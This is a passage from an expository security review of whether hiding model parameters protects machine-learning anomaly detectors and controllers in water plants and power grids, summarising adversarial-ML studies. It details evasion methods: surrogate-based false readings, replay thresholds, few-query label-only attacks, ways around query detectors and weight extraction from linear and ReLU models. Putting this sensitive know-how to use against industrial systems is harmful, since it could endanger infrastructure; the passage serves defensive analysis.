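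How well secrecy protects an anomaly detector depends on how many plants use the same one. If a vendor sells one trained model to 50 utilities, an intruder can buy or steal one copy and practise on it. If a utility has trained its own, an intruder has to steal the weights or practise on a surrogate, because a failed test on the real detector may set off the alarm.

Swire also distinguishes traps from surveillance. An intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one filmed by a hidden camera learns nothing. He therefore thinks openness may suit firewalls but not intrusion detection. An anomaly detector works like the hidden camera until operators act on an alarm. Once they close a valve or lock an account, the intruder can infer that the last false readings were detected. In a comment on a blog by Shostack, a security specialist, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how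 much attackers learn from an attack.

Secrecy is least reliable against the most dangerous attackers. Swire advises defenders to assume that a determined and competent enemy knows all the flaws that the defenders know they have. Hiding details works better against unskilled attackers, who follow someone else's script and get stuck when a step fails.

When few people attack a plant, its designers also have fewer chances to learn of flaws from attacks and fix them. If the first serious attack could empty a tank or damage a generator, experts have to find the flaws beforehand, and secrecy can make this harder.

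### Defences that hid the gradient

Machine-learning researchers have tried a form of obscurity called gradient masking, which makes the gradient that an attacker would follow unavailable, tiny or noisy. For example, the designer may compress each image before the network classifies it. Attacks that follow the gradient fail against a masked model, but the inputs that would mislead it still exist.

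In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the first decade of research on adversarial machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that attackers can easily get around gradient masking by using a smoother surrogate model.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between its loss on the worst inputs that exist and its loss on the inputs that the attack finds. A defence with high obscurity looks strong only because the attack used to test it is weak.

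They then tried stronger attacks on several published defences for image classifiers. One of these attacks, SPSA, needs the model's scores but not its weights, because it estimates the gradient instead of calculating it. The attacker makes two copies of an image, nudges every pixel in the first up or down at random, makes the opposite changes in the second, and compares the model's scores for the two. Averaging the results over many such pairs gives the estimate.

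| Defence | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing the image | 15% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 36% | About 1% |
| Removing suspected tampering with a second network | 75% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards what a generative model finds likely | 75% | About 10% |
| Adversarial training (training on attacked images) | 47% | No lower: 51% under SPSA |

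Only adversarial training, which changes the model's behaviour and hides nothing, held up. (The rows come from two sets of images with different limits on the attacker, so they don't rank the defences against each other.)

Uesato and colleagues also tested a defence that, like an anomaly detector, flags images to which a generative model assigns a low probability. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 99.7% of attacks by someone who did not know about it. An attacker who had the generative model could search for images that were misleading but had a high probability under the model, and the defence caught none of those.

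These results are stronger evidence against hiding the gradient than against hiding the parameters. In every successful attack, the attacker either had the weights or could query the model freely. The defence that used a second network to clean images had won a competition against more than 100 attacks by people with no access to it, so secrecy protected it until someone obtained a copy. SPSA requires queries, so a plant intruder who can't query the detector can't use it.

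Obscurity of this kind also hinders the defender's own engineers. If they can't find a model's failures with the standard attacks, they can't tell before deployment whether it might fail catastrophically. Uesato and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer models that are easy to attack in tests.

### Hiding which inputs matter

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, propose hiding only how important each input is to the decision. They accept that some attacks will succeed and want the defender to be able to detect them and recover.

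In one example, a legitimate input has two features and a malicious one has neither. The model accepts any input with at least one of them. An attacker who probes the model can find three inputs it accepts: one with only the first feature, one with only the second, and one with both. If the attacker uses an input with a single feature, the defender can retrain the model to require the other. An input with both is identical to legitimate data, so no retraining on these features can exclude it. An attacker who picks at random among the three will choose this input one time in three.

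A strict model that requires both features is harder to get past, but every successful attack does lasting damage. With ten features, a random input passes the strict model once in 1,024 attempts, and any input that passes matches the legitimate data exactly. A model that checks only one of the ten lets through half of all random inputs, but only one in 512 of those is an exact match.

In a plant, the operator could leave a few pressure sensors out of the main detector and check them separately. An intruder who stole the detector's weights would not learn about the second check. The choice of sensors is more like a key than the weights are, because it is a small secret and the operator can change it later. However, leaving sensors out makes the main detector easier to pass, and an intruder who can make all the readings agree, as in the attacks on grid state estimation, would pass both checks.

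### Randomising the model

A defender can also make the model unpredictable. Sethi and colleagues describe a filter that deliberately gives the right answer only 80% of the time, but few plant operators would accept an alarm with that error rate. Other designers train several models and pick one at random for each input. Sethi and colleagues cite a proof that picking each model equally often is best against targeted attacks, but that not randomising is better against attackers who will settle for any input that gets through.

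Randomising works only if the models fail on different inputs. The random resizing in the table above failed because the attacker could look for a change that worked on average across all the sizes and paddings. Biggio and Roli considered it an open question how much randomisation hinders an attacker trying to build a surrogate.

### Nine attacks on hardened and unhardened models

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines whether a defender loses anything by revealing whether its image classifier is an ordinary model or one hardened against attack by adversarial training or similar methods. The two groups of models fail on different inputs.

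They ran nine transfer attacks using 181 models, 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The attacker could not query the target. The images came from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes) and ImageNet (larger ones in 1,000 classes). This table gives the average percentage of images that the targets got wrong. The ranges cover three hardened surrogates for each collection.

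| Images | Target | No attack | Unhardened surrogate | Hardened surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unhardened | 6.0 | 77.4 | 20.7–28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardened | 12.3 | 14.8 | 19.4–21.3 |
| ImageNet | Unhardened | 24.2 | 57.4 | 29.6–32.4 |
| ImageNet | Hardened | 28.3 | 30.0 | 31.8–32.7 |

On average, attackers did better when their surrogate and the target were both hardened or both unhardened. On ImageNet, however, two of the weaker attacks did better against hardened targets with an unhardened surrogate. The hardened surrogate's degree of robustness made little difference. Earlier evaluations had used only unhardened surrogates and so had underestimated the threat to hardened models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an unhardened surrogate added 4.6 percentage points to a hardened model's error rate, whereas the best with a hardened surrogate added 17.2.

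### The game for one attack

Since matching helps, the attacker would like to know which kind of model the defender has chosen. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the percentages of images misclassified are:

| | Defender uses an unhardened model | Defender uses a hardened model |
|---|---|---|
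| **Attacker uses an unhardened surrogate** | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| **Attacker uses a hardened surrogate** | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces its choice, the attacker matches it and gets 58.16 against an unhardened model or 36.41 against a hardened one. The defender therefore does best to harden.

If the choice stays secret, the defender can do slightly better by sometimes using the unhardened model. Let q be the probability that it does so. The best q makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

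58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q = 6.40/29.72, or about 21.5%, and the attacker's payoff is then 36.07 with either surrogate. Disclosure therefore raises the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about one extra error in 300 images.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both sets of images. Disclosure left the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

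The effect of secrecy is small because the attacker can predict what a sensible defender will do. In the VNI-FGSM game, the attacker should use a hardened surrogate about 95% of the time even when told nothing about the defender's choice. Hardening the model matters far more than hiding whether it is hardened. Under this attack, a defender known to use an unhardened model would have 58.16% of images misclassified.

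The study provides little direct evidence about control systems, because it covers image classifiers and the defender discloses one fact, not the weights. Fenaux and colleagues assume throughout that the weights are secret and that query limits keep other attackers out, so they did not measure how much either protection helps.

### Announcing a policy without revealing the choice

From these results, Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. But the whole loss arises because their version of the open game, as they state, requires the defender to commit to one fixed model and announce it.

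Suppose the defender instead publishes its policy of using an unhardened model with probability 21.5% and keeps only the outcome of the draw secret. The attacker still gets 36.07 with either surrogate. The same holds for any zero-sum game of this kind, because the defender's best mix already allows for an attacker who knows it. Disclosing the policy therefore does not help the attacker, which agrees with Kerckhoffs's principle. In his terms, the policy is the system and the draw is a small key that the defender can replace by drawing again.

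The draw does have to stay secret. If it leaks, the attacker matches whichever model is in use and on average gets

0.215 × 58.16 + 0.785 × 36.41 ≈ 41.1

which is 4.7 points worse for the defender than always hardening and saying so. With these payoffs, mixing is worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below about 7%. A defender who isn't that sure of keeping the secret should use the hardened model every time, and then loses nothing by announcing it.

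## Experiments comparing attackers with and without the parameters

In laboratory tests, attackers who lack a model's parameters usually do worse than attackers who have them, but they often still defeat the model. In some tests both kinds of attacker reduce the model's accuracy equally, while in others the difference between them amounts to most of the model's accuracy. The difference depends on how many readings the attacker can alter, what they have recorded beforehand, and what the researchers mean by "black-box".

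### Two attackers on two water systems

Erba and colleagues ran the first such comparison for industrial anomaly detectors. They trained one autoencoder detector on a year of simulated readings from C-Town, taken every 15 minutes. They trained another on two weeks of readings from WADI, a real water-distribution testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, with 82 sensors read every second. The data also include 14 physical attacks on C-Town and 15 on WADI, which the attackers in the experiment tried to hide.

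The experiments measured recall, here the share of time steps during an attack that the detector flags. Without any concealment, recall was 0.60 on C-Town and 0.68 on WADI.

The white-box attacker has an exact copy of the detector. They find the reading that contributes most to the error, try other values from that sensor's normal range, and keep the one that lowers the error most. They repeat this until the error is below the threshold or they run out of attempts.

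The black-box attacker has no copy of the detector and sends it no queries. They listen to the plant's traffic during normal operation and train an autoencoder on it. When the real readings become abnormal, the autoencoder turns them into readings that fit the patterns it has learned, and the attacker sends those to SCADA. The attacker only needs to produce normal-looking readings, which any good detector of this kind has to accept. This isn't quite a transfer attack, because the attacker never works out how to mislead a stand-in detector.

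| Readings the attacker can alter | System | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | C-Town | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All | WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| One controller's | C-Town | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| One controller's | WADI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

On C-Town, knowing the parameters gave attackers no advantage, whether they could alter every reading or controlled one PLC. On WADI, it helped in both cases. When attackers could alter every reading, the detector's recall was more than four times as high against the black-box attacker as against the one who knew the parameters. When they controlled one PLC, it was three times as high. Even so, the black-box attacker roughly halved the detector's recall.

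The white-box and black-box attackers tied on C-Town, but not for every number of sensors they could alter. With 15 to 35 well-chosen readings out of 43, the white-box attacker did better, holding the detector's recall to 0.15–0.22, compared with 0.35–0.38 for the black-box attacker. A likely reason is that the black-box attacker's network produces a complete set of readings that agree with each other, but the attacker can send only some of them. The white-box attacker can search for values that fit the readings they can't change.

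At a recall of 0.14, the detector would still flag about 28 of the 200 time steps in a 50-hour attack on C-Town, so operators would see some sign of the attack.

Erba and colleagues also tried the black-box attack, without changing the attacker's network, on two detectors with other architectures. When the attacker controlled every C-Town reading, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the recurrent network and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional one, so hiding the detector's architecture would have given little protection here.

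They then tried both methods on the running testbed, repeating five physical manipulations. The detector caught four of the five when they were not concealed, and none when either method was used to conceal them. The black-box method was also faster, taking about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings on the recorded WADI data, compared with 0.6 seconds for the white-box search.

### When plain replay fails

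When the attacker controlled every reading, replay, which does not require knowing the parameters, did at least as well as the white-box attack in the table. An attacker who knows the parameters could also use replay, so the white-box figures understate what such an attacker could achieve.

Replay fails when the attacker controls too little of the plant's data. With 25 of C-Town's 43 readings replayed, the detector's recall rose to 0.94, compared with 0.60 for an attack with no concealment, because the detector picked up the mismatch between the old readings and the current ones. On WADI, recall was 0.15 with 80 of the 82 readings replayed and 0.55 with 70. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay hides an attack only if the attacker controls about 95% of the readings.

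### Recordings as a substitute for weights

The black-box attacker needed little data. On C-Town, a quarter of the year's readings worked almost as well as all of them, reducing the detector's recall to 0.16. With 5% of the readings, or about 18 days, recall was 0.22. On WADI, 16 hours of readings reduced recall to 0.24, which was lower than with the full two weeks. (A sentence in the paper's appendix gives 0.50 for this case, but the results table and the main text give 0.24.) Erba and colleagues suggest that WADI is small and repetitive enough for a short recording to cover its behaviour.

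These figures probably overstate what an attacker could do, because the researchers picked the readings at random from the whole period. A real intruder who listened for 16 hours in a row would see fewer kinds of operation.

Still, the results suggest that process data may be a more important secret than the weights. Encrypting the plant's traffic would deprive the black-box attacker of training data and also hinder the white-box attacker, who needs the current readings to calculate false ones.

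Hiding only part of the process data helps much less than hiding all of it. An intruder who could read and alter just one PLC's sensors still reduced recall to 0.39 on C-Town and 0.45 on WADI, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 for one who could read the whole plant. On WADI, hiding the parameters from an intruder with one PLC made a bigger difference, raising recall from 0.12 to 0.36. Hiding process data works better than hiding parameters only if the operator can protect nearly all of the data, which is difficult with equipment that doesn't support encryption.

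### Surrogates on the power grid

Researchers who study power grids usually have the attacker build a surrogate. An early example is *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (Niazazari and Livani, 2019), which attacked a neural network that identifies whether a disturbance was caused by switching on a line, switching on a capacitor bank, or a fault. Niazazari and Livani simulated 1,344 events on a small grid, used most of them for the real classifier, and gave the attacker 200, 150 of them for training.

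False voltage readings calculated using the surrogate misled the hidden classifier in 76% of cases, close to the success rate on the surrogate itself. The attacks worked better as the attacker's training set grew from 25 events to 150. However, the surrogate and the hidden classifier were trained on data from the same simulation, so their outputs probably matched more closely than those of an intruder's model and a utility's would.

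*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) also gives the attacker the detector's past outputs. In its scenario, an attacker damages power lines and blocks the measurements from that area. The control centre uses a detector to work out which lines are affected from the measurements that still arrive, and the attacker falsifies a few of these, from neighbouring buses, to mislead the detector.

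The attacker has eavesdropped on local measurements and on the detector's earlier outputs for the same area. They train a surrogate model to reproduce those outputs (distillation) and another network to correct the remaining differences. They then use the surrogate to calculate the false readings, without querying the detector.

The table shows the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of damaged lines it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Each attacker could change up to nine readings by up to 25%.

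| Attack | 30-bus grid | 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.774 | 0.749 |
| Random false readings | 0.720 | 0.714 |
| Query attack (ZOO) | 0.541 | 0.656 |
| Query attack (ALA) | 0.535 | 0.703 |
| Distillation, no queries | 0.517 | 0.627 |

The distillation attack did more damage than either query attack, except on the smaller grid when the attackers could change 12 or 15 readings. In those cases, both query attacks did more damage. Errors in the surrogate may have limited the distillation attack, while the query attackers could adjust their changes using the real detector's outputs.

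The comparison doesn't include a white-box attacker, so it doesn't measure how much knowing the parameters would have helped. The attacker knows the layout and electrical properties of the targeted area, so the attack is closer to grey-box.

It does show that a detector's outputs can reveal much of what its owner has tried to hide by keeping the weights secret. Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting the confidence scores or making them coarser. They didn't test either measure, but both would leave engineers free to inspect the model itself.

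### A benchmark with a random-noise control

Islam and Shihavuddin's *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) reports the largest gaps between white-box and transfer attacks. They tested eight types of detector, two of which use simulated quantum circuits, on data from a small power-system testbed with two generators, two lines and four relays. The detectors label each set of measurements as an attack or a natural event.

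For the transfer attacks, the surrogate was a small neural network trained on the same data as the detectors, with the same input scaling. The table's scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and guessing would give about 0.50. The middle columns show the share of its score that each detector kept under attack. The last column, the control, shows how many of the detector's answers changed when the researchers added random noise of the same maximum size as the transfer attack.

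| Detector | Score before attack | Kept under transfer attack | Kept under white-box attack | Answers changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum kernel classifier | 0.563 | 0.886 | 0.023 | 45% |
| Logistic regression | 0.514 | 0.838 | 0.214 | 8% |
| Classical kernel classifier | 0.587 | 0.707 | 0.243 | 24% |

The detectors were barely better than guessing even before anyone attacked them. The transfer attack reduced the quantum classifier's score to 0.499, which is chance, and the white-box attack reduced it to 0.013, which means it was wrong almost every time. An operator couldn't rely on the classifier in either case, so hiding the parameters is less effective in practice than it looks from these figures.

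Part of the gap came from a poor surrogate, which labelled 96.6% of its inputs as attacks. When Islam and Shihavuddin used two better-fitted surrogates, the quantum classifier kept a smaller share of its score (0.74 and 0.70), but still far more than the 0.023 it kept under the white-box attack.

Secrecy gave no advantage against an attacker who could query the detector and see its scores. With about 600 queries per input, this attacker reduced the quantum classifier to 0.007, slightly below the white-box result. The same method reduced a detector built from decision trees from 0.62 to 0.09. An intruder in a plant could rarely send that many test inputs unnoticed, but a vendor's online service might allow it.

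The noise control matters most on the two simulated grids that Islam and Shihavuddin used to check their findings. Random noise of the same size as the attacks was enough to make most of the detectors useless there, so these tests can't show how much knowing the parameters helps an attacker. The quantum classifier kept only 0.05 to 0.08 more of its score under the transfer attack than under the white-box one, but this small difference doesn't show that secrecy is useless.

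### Attacks that obey the physics

The simulated grids also had a conventional bad-data check of the kind that false data injection evades. It flagged every set of readings that the researchers had altered without regard to the laws of power flow. When attacks had to obey those laws, knowing the parameters helped attackers more. Small attacks calculated on neural-network and similar surrogates kept only a fifth to a third of their usual effect on tree-based detectors. White-box attacks that obeyed the same laws still reduced an accurate neural network's score from about 0.99 to 0.30.

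Knowing the type of model also helped attackers. On the testbed data, physically consistent attacks calculated on one tree-based model lowered the scores of other tree-based models by 0.07–0.24 more than random noise did, but lowered those of other types by at most 0.06. In the water systems, by contrast, the detector's architecture made little difference.

A likely explanation is that the two tasks are different. The water detectors all learn what normal operation looks like, and anyone who records the plant's data can train a model to learn the same thing. A classifier learns a boundary between two labels, and two models can place that boundary differently where they have little data. An attacker who relies on a surrogate may then change the input in a way that doesn't fool the real classifier.

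### Whether black-box attacks are a limited threat

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *QSTAformer*, present a model that predicts whether a grid's voltage will recover in the first seconds after a fault. They do not test black-box attacks, which they dismiss as a limited threat to power systems. They argue that a black-box attacker has to send many queries, learns little from each, and is easy to detect in critical infrastructure.

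That is reasonable for an attacker who depends on queries, but the attackers in the C-Town and distillation experiments sent none. The disagreement is also partly about terminology. Li and colleagues' grey-box attacker knows what kind of data the model takes and uses the model's output probabilities to improve the false readings. Other researchers would call that a black-box attacker with queries.

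On a simulated 39-bus grid, a grey-box attacker, who lacked the model's parameters, had to make larger changes to the readings than a white-box attacker, who had them. Hiding the parameters did not prevent the attack, however. One method reduced the model's accuracy from above 99% to about 20%, and two others made it fail completely as the changes grew.

Adversarial training restored accuracy under attack to 95% or more against both white-box and grey-box attackers. Li and colleagues mixed attacked and clean samples, then split the mixture into training and test sets. The test attacks were therefore much like those the model had trained on, and an attacker who calculated new ones against the retrained model might do better.

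### False readings for learned controllers

All these models advise or warn people, but a learned controller acts directly on its readings, so false readings can make it do damage by itself. Engineers usually train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions in a simulation and learns which ones earn the highest reward.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), an early study using Atari games, raised the possibility that hiding the controller might defeat attackers entirely. Unlike an image classifier, which learns from a fixed set of examples, each controller gathers its own training data as it learns, so an attacker's copy might be too different from the original to be useful.

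Later work on a building's battery suggests otherwise. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) trained controllers to charge and discharge the battery so that the building drew less power from the grid. Their simulation used real data from homes in California.

The white-box attacker first tried to make the controller choose any action other than its usual one. This worked almost every time but had little effect on power use, because the new action was often nearly the same as the old one. When the attacker aimed for the worst possible action at each step, power use more than tripled, but the false readings were obviously wrong. A compromise, which only tried to switch the controller between charging and discharging, had more than twice the effect of the first attack, with similar changes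 to the readings. The attacker therefore needed to know which actions would do harm, as well as the weights.

The black-box attacker trained a copy of the controller on its past readings and actions, then used the copy to calculate the attack. Power use still rose significantly, though the attacker had to distort the readings more to match the effect of the white-box attack. Broda-Milian and colleagues consider the black-box attack more practical, since anyone with access to the controller's readings could collect such a history.

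Attacks also had only about a quarter as much effect on a controller that chose from a fixed list of charging levels as on one that could choose any level. An operator could publish this design choice without losing its benefit.

Some controllers are so fragile that an attacker needs hardly any knowledge to disrupt them. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) tested agents that had won competitions at running simulated power grids. Random attacks cut their performance by more than 70%. The white-box attack was much stronger than the simpler methods, but a black-box attacker also did consistently well after learning which lines were critical. The grid largely determines which lines are critical, so keeping the controller's weights secret doesn't hide that information.

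Surrogates are less reliable for other tasks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares attacks on controllers for simulated physical tasks such as moving a robot. When the attacker had the controller's network, a simple gradient attack worked fairly well in every task. Without the network, the results of most methods varied widely from task to task. According to the paper, this happens because the surrogate's gradients don't match the way the real controller makes decisions, and because the false readings become too closely fitted to the surrogate. The paper's own method was the strongest in both settings, which shows that better attacks can partly overcome these problems.

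There is less evidence for vehicles. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) examines several fast attacks, with and without access to the model, on a system that manages energy use in extended-range electric delivery vehicles. But the paper concerns fuel and battery use, and road tests on production vehicles provide more evidence about steering and braking.

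### White-box access as a tool for defenders

Engineers use white-box attacks both to measure the danger and to improve controllers. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, argue that earlier voltage controllers remain vulnerable because their designers typically considered only random or black-box disturbances. They trained a controller against white-box attacks instead, and in simulations it kept voltages stable under attack.

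An older experiment gives an idea of how much time access can save. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat 20 opponents in a simulated football game. Some programs could see only the pitch, while others could also see the opponent's internal activations. The best of those that could see the activations did as well after 5 million steps of practice as the pitch-only programs did after 50 million, and they were still ahead at the end of training.

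Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage for defenders, since a model's developers normally have access to its internals and attackers do not. Secrecy preserves that advantage, but it also leaves an outside auditor with no more access than an attacker. If the football result carried over to control systems, an auditor without access would need about ten times as much testing to find the same weaknesses.

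### Simulators, footholds and weak baselines

Nearly all of these comparisons use simulations or recorded data, and both can make a detector look better than it is. In the power-system benchmark, 46% of the test measurements had a near-copy in the training data. When Islam and Shihavuddin kept whole recordings out of training, their best detector's score fell from 0.905 to 0.594. An experiment on a detector that has partly memorised its test data provides little evidence of how much secrecy would protect the same detector in a plant.

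The experiments also begin after the intruder has broken in. Niazazari and Livani, for example, assume an attacker who has watched the grid for long enough or compromised computers inside a utility. Experiments like these can't measure how often intruders get that far, or whether those who do would also find the parameters. Broda-Milian and colleagues note that an attacker could copy a controller from a backup server, through an employee, or with low-level access to the machine that runs it. If a break-in usually exposes the parameters too, the black-box results apply to an attacker whom operators will seldom face.

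Weak attacks can distort the comparison in either direction. The white-box search on C-Town used no gradients and stopped after a set number of attempts, so its tie with the black-box attack may partly reflect a poor search. In the benchmark, random noise changed 45% of the quantum classifier's answers, but the typical change that one query attack needed to mislead it was nearly seven times as large as that noise. Results from that attack alone would have made the quantum classifier look like the safest detector, when it was the most fragile.

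Researchers can also give a black-box attacker help that a real one wouldn't have. Erba and colleagues chose the shape of the attacker's network after checking which shapes hid the attacks best. An intruder who can't query the detector would have to test the shapes on a detector of their own.

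## Experiments on attacking or copying a hidden model through its inputs and outputs

An attacker who can't read a model's files may still be able to use the model or watch it work. With enough of its outputs, they can search for an input that misleads it or work out its weights. Researchers have made both methods much more efficient in recent years, mostly in tests on small networks and image classifiers, and have broken several defences against them. A control network that accepts no outside queries blocks many but not all of these attacks.

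### Searching with scores and with labels

A score-based attacker sees a number with each answer, such as a classifier's confidence or the error ε of the water detector. They change the input slightly and keep the change if the number moves in the direction they want. The Square attack, for example, does this with random changes to an image. In tests described in *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), the attack reduced an ordinary image classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 36.6% with 100 queries per image, and to 0.2% with 1,000.

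A label-only attacker sees just the model's final answer, such as "alarm" or "no alarm". Most small changes to the input leave the label unchanged, so they reveal little. The attacker therefore starts with a large change that does alter the label, then repeatedly halves the distance to find the boundary where the label switches. Next, they try other directions to see whether the boundary is closer. A method called RayS moves every pixel either up or down by the same amount. It reverses the direction for one block of pixels at a time and keeps the reversal if the boundary gets closer. As the blocks get smaller, the pattern of ups and downs approaches the one a white-box attacker would calculate from the gradient.

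*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version, DPAttack. It takes its first direction from statistics of the image, which requires no queries, and then reverses patches that already share a direction. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet photographs on which each attack misled a standard classifier while changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range.

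| Label-only attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 6.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 23.0 |
| RayS | 16.5 | 25.0 | 89.5 | 97.5 |
| ADBA | 22.5 | 49.5 | 93.5 | 99.0 |
| DPAttack | 55.0 | 66.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

With a limit of 1,000 queries, half of DPAttack's successful attacks took 36 queries or fewer. Against four commercial image-labelling services, it typically needed 10 to 20 queries. Attackers need so few because a rough estimate of the gradient's direction is enough. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that an attacker who gets the signs right for the largest 20–30% of the gradient's components can succeed more than 70% of the time.

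### What a failed query costs in a plant

A failed query to an image service returns the correct label, and nobody notices. An intruder in a plant is trying to hide abnormal readings, for which the correct label is "alarm", so every failed query sets off the alarm. A label-only search can't avoid failed queries, because it finds the boundary by testing points on both sides of it. If each query had an even chance of setting off the alarm, an intruder would get through ten queries unnoticed about once in 1,000 attempts.

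The search would also be slow. The C-Town detector averages its error over 45 minutes, so an intruder would have to hold each set of false readings for about that long to get a clear answer. At that rate, 36 queries take 27 hours and 1,000 take about a month. Unlike a photograph, the plant's true state keeps changing during the search, so early answers may no longer apply by the end.

A score-based search can be harder to notice. If the detector sends ε to SCADA for operators to see, an intruder could make tiny changes to the readings during normal operation and observe how ε changes while keeping it well below the alarm threshold. Natural variation in the plant would add noise to the results, and the gradient during normal operation may differ from the gradient during an attack. Displaying only the alarm removes this option, but staff can then no longer see the error rising before it reaches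 the threshold.

### Coarser outputs, rate limits and noise

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise to them. Attackers then have to work from labels alone, which Lee and colleagues say can take tens of thousands of similar queries. Hiding an image classifier's scores gives much less protection against DPAttack, which often needs only a few dozen queries.

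Rate limits have become less effective for the same reason. A limit of 100 queries per image would have stopped HSJA on 85% of the photographs in the table but DPAttack on only 34%. Even with a limit of 10, one variant of DPAttack succeeded on 37%. An attacker can also get round a per-account limit by using several accounts.

A defender can instead add random noise to every input before the model sees it, so that the attacker can't tell whether their own change or the noise moved the score. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, a small amount of noise raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy under 1,000 Square queries from 0.2% to 53.2%. It also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 96.3% to 92.0%, which more than doubled the number of errors. Doubling the noise raised accuracy under attack to 66.2% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 89.2%. In an anomaly detector, the same trade-off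 would mean more false alarms or missed faults every day, even if nobody ever attacked.

### Detectors that look for similar queries

Query attacks usually send many near-copies of one input, which a defender can look for. An early design compared only queries from the same account, so attackers could evade it by using several accounts. A later one, Blacklight, keeps one record of all users' queries. It cuts each query into segments, turns them into short codes called hashes, and flags a new query when too many of its hashes match those of an earlier one.

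Attackers responded by making their queries look less alike. One adaptive attack, OARS, adds random changes to its queries and uses the detector's responses to learn how different the queries need to be. Liu and colleagues added random noise to DPAttack's search direction, and Blacklight detected none of their attacks. Lee and colleagues also evaded Blacklight, using queries that were close to each other but produced different hashes.

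Lee and colleagues then built a two-stage detector. The first stage compares random parts of the queries and keeps the random choices secret, like one of Kerckhoffs's replaceable keys. The second stage examines the model's scores over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores depend on one another. Frames from a security camera also look alike, but they expect the frames' scores to vary independently.

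The new detector caught up to 100% of attack sequences and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors. It also withstood OARS. The other attacks listed (Boundary Attack, HSJA, SimBA and Square) are older than DPAttack, which can succeed with few queries, leaving a detector less to examine.

This design would probably work badly on a plant's own readings. A tank's level barely changes from one minute to the next, so normal data would look like a series of near-copies. The anomaly detector's errors are also likely to be correlated over time, because the plant changes slowly. Even a 6% false-alarm rate would burden operators with about ten false alarms a week at one sequence an hour. Query monitoring is better suited to a vendor's online service, because many unrelated customers send data to the service.

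### Copying a linear model

An attacker needs a model's outputs only while copying it. They can then test any number of false readings on the copy in private.

A linear model is the easiest to copy. If it has n weights and a bias b, its score is

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An input of all zeros returns the bias b. An input with the first reading set to 1 and the rest to 0 returns w₁ + b, and subtracting b gives the weight w₁. The attacker can find the other weights the same way, so a linear model with n readings takes n + 1 queries, or 44 for a linear detector that takes in C-Town's 43 readings.

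Each input and its score give one equation, so any n + 1 inputs that are different enough from each other will do to solve for the weights, even if they aren't zeros and ones. An intruder who can see both the readings and the scores in SCADA could therefore copy a linear detector from 44 recorded snapshots of normal operation, without sending any queries. Rounding the displayed score would make this harder, because a plant's readings tend to move together, so small errors in the score would cause large errors in the weights.

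An intruder who sees only alarms can find 43 points on the boundary by repeated halving, which takes about 860 queries at 20 per point. Those points determine the boundary, which alone determines when the alarm sounds. But many of these queries would set off the alarm.

### Weights in the kinks of a ReLU network

Many neural networks consist of neurons called ReLUs. Each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore made up of flat pieces, like a sheet of folded paper, with a fold wherever a neuron switches between zero and a positive output. The slopes on either side of a fold reveal the weights of the neuron that caused it.

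Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂)

The first neuron switches at the point (1, 3), because 3×1 − 3 = 0. The output's slopes in the two directions are 7 and −1 where the neuron is on, and 1 and 1 where it is off. The second neuron contributes equally on both sides, so it cancels out when the slopes are subtracted. The difference is (6, −2), which is twice the first neuron's weights, (3, −1).

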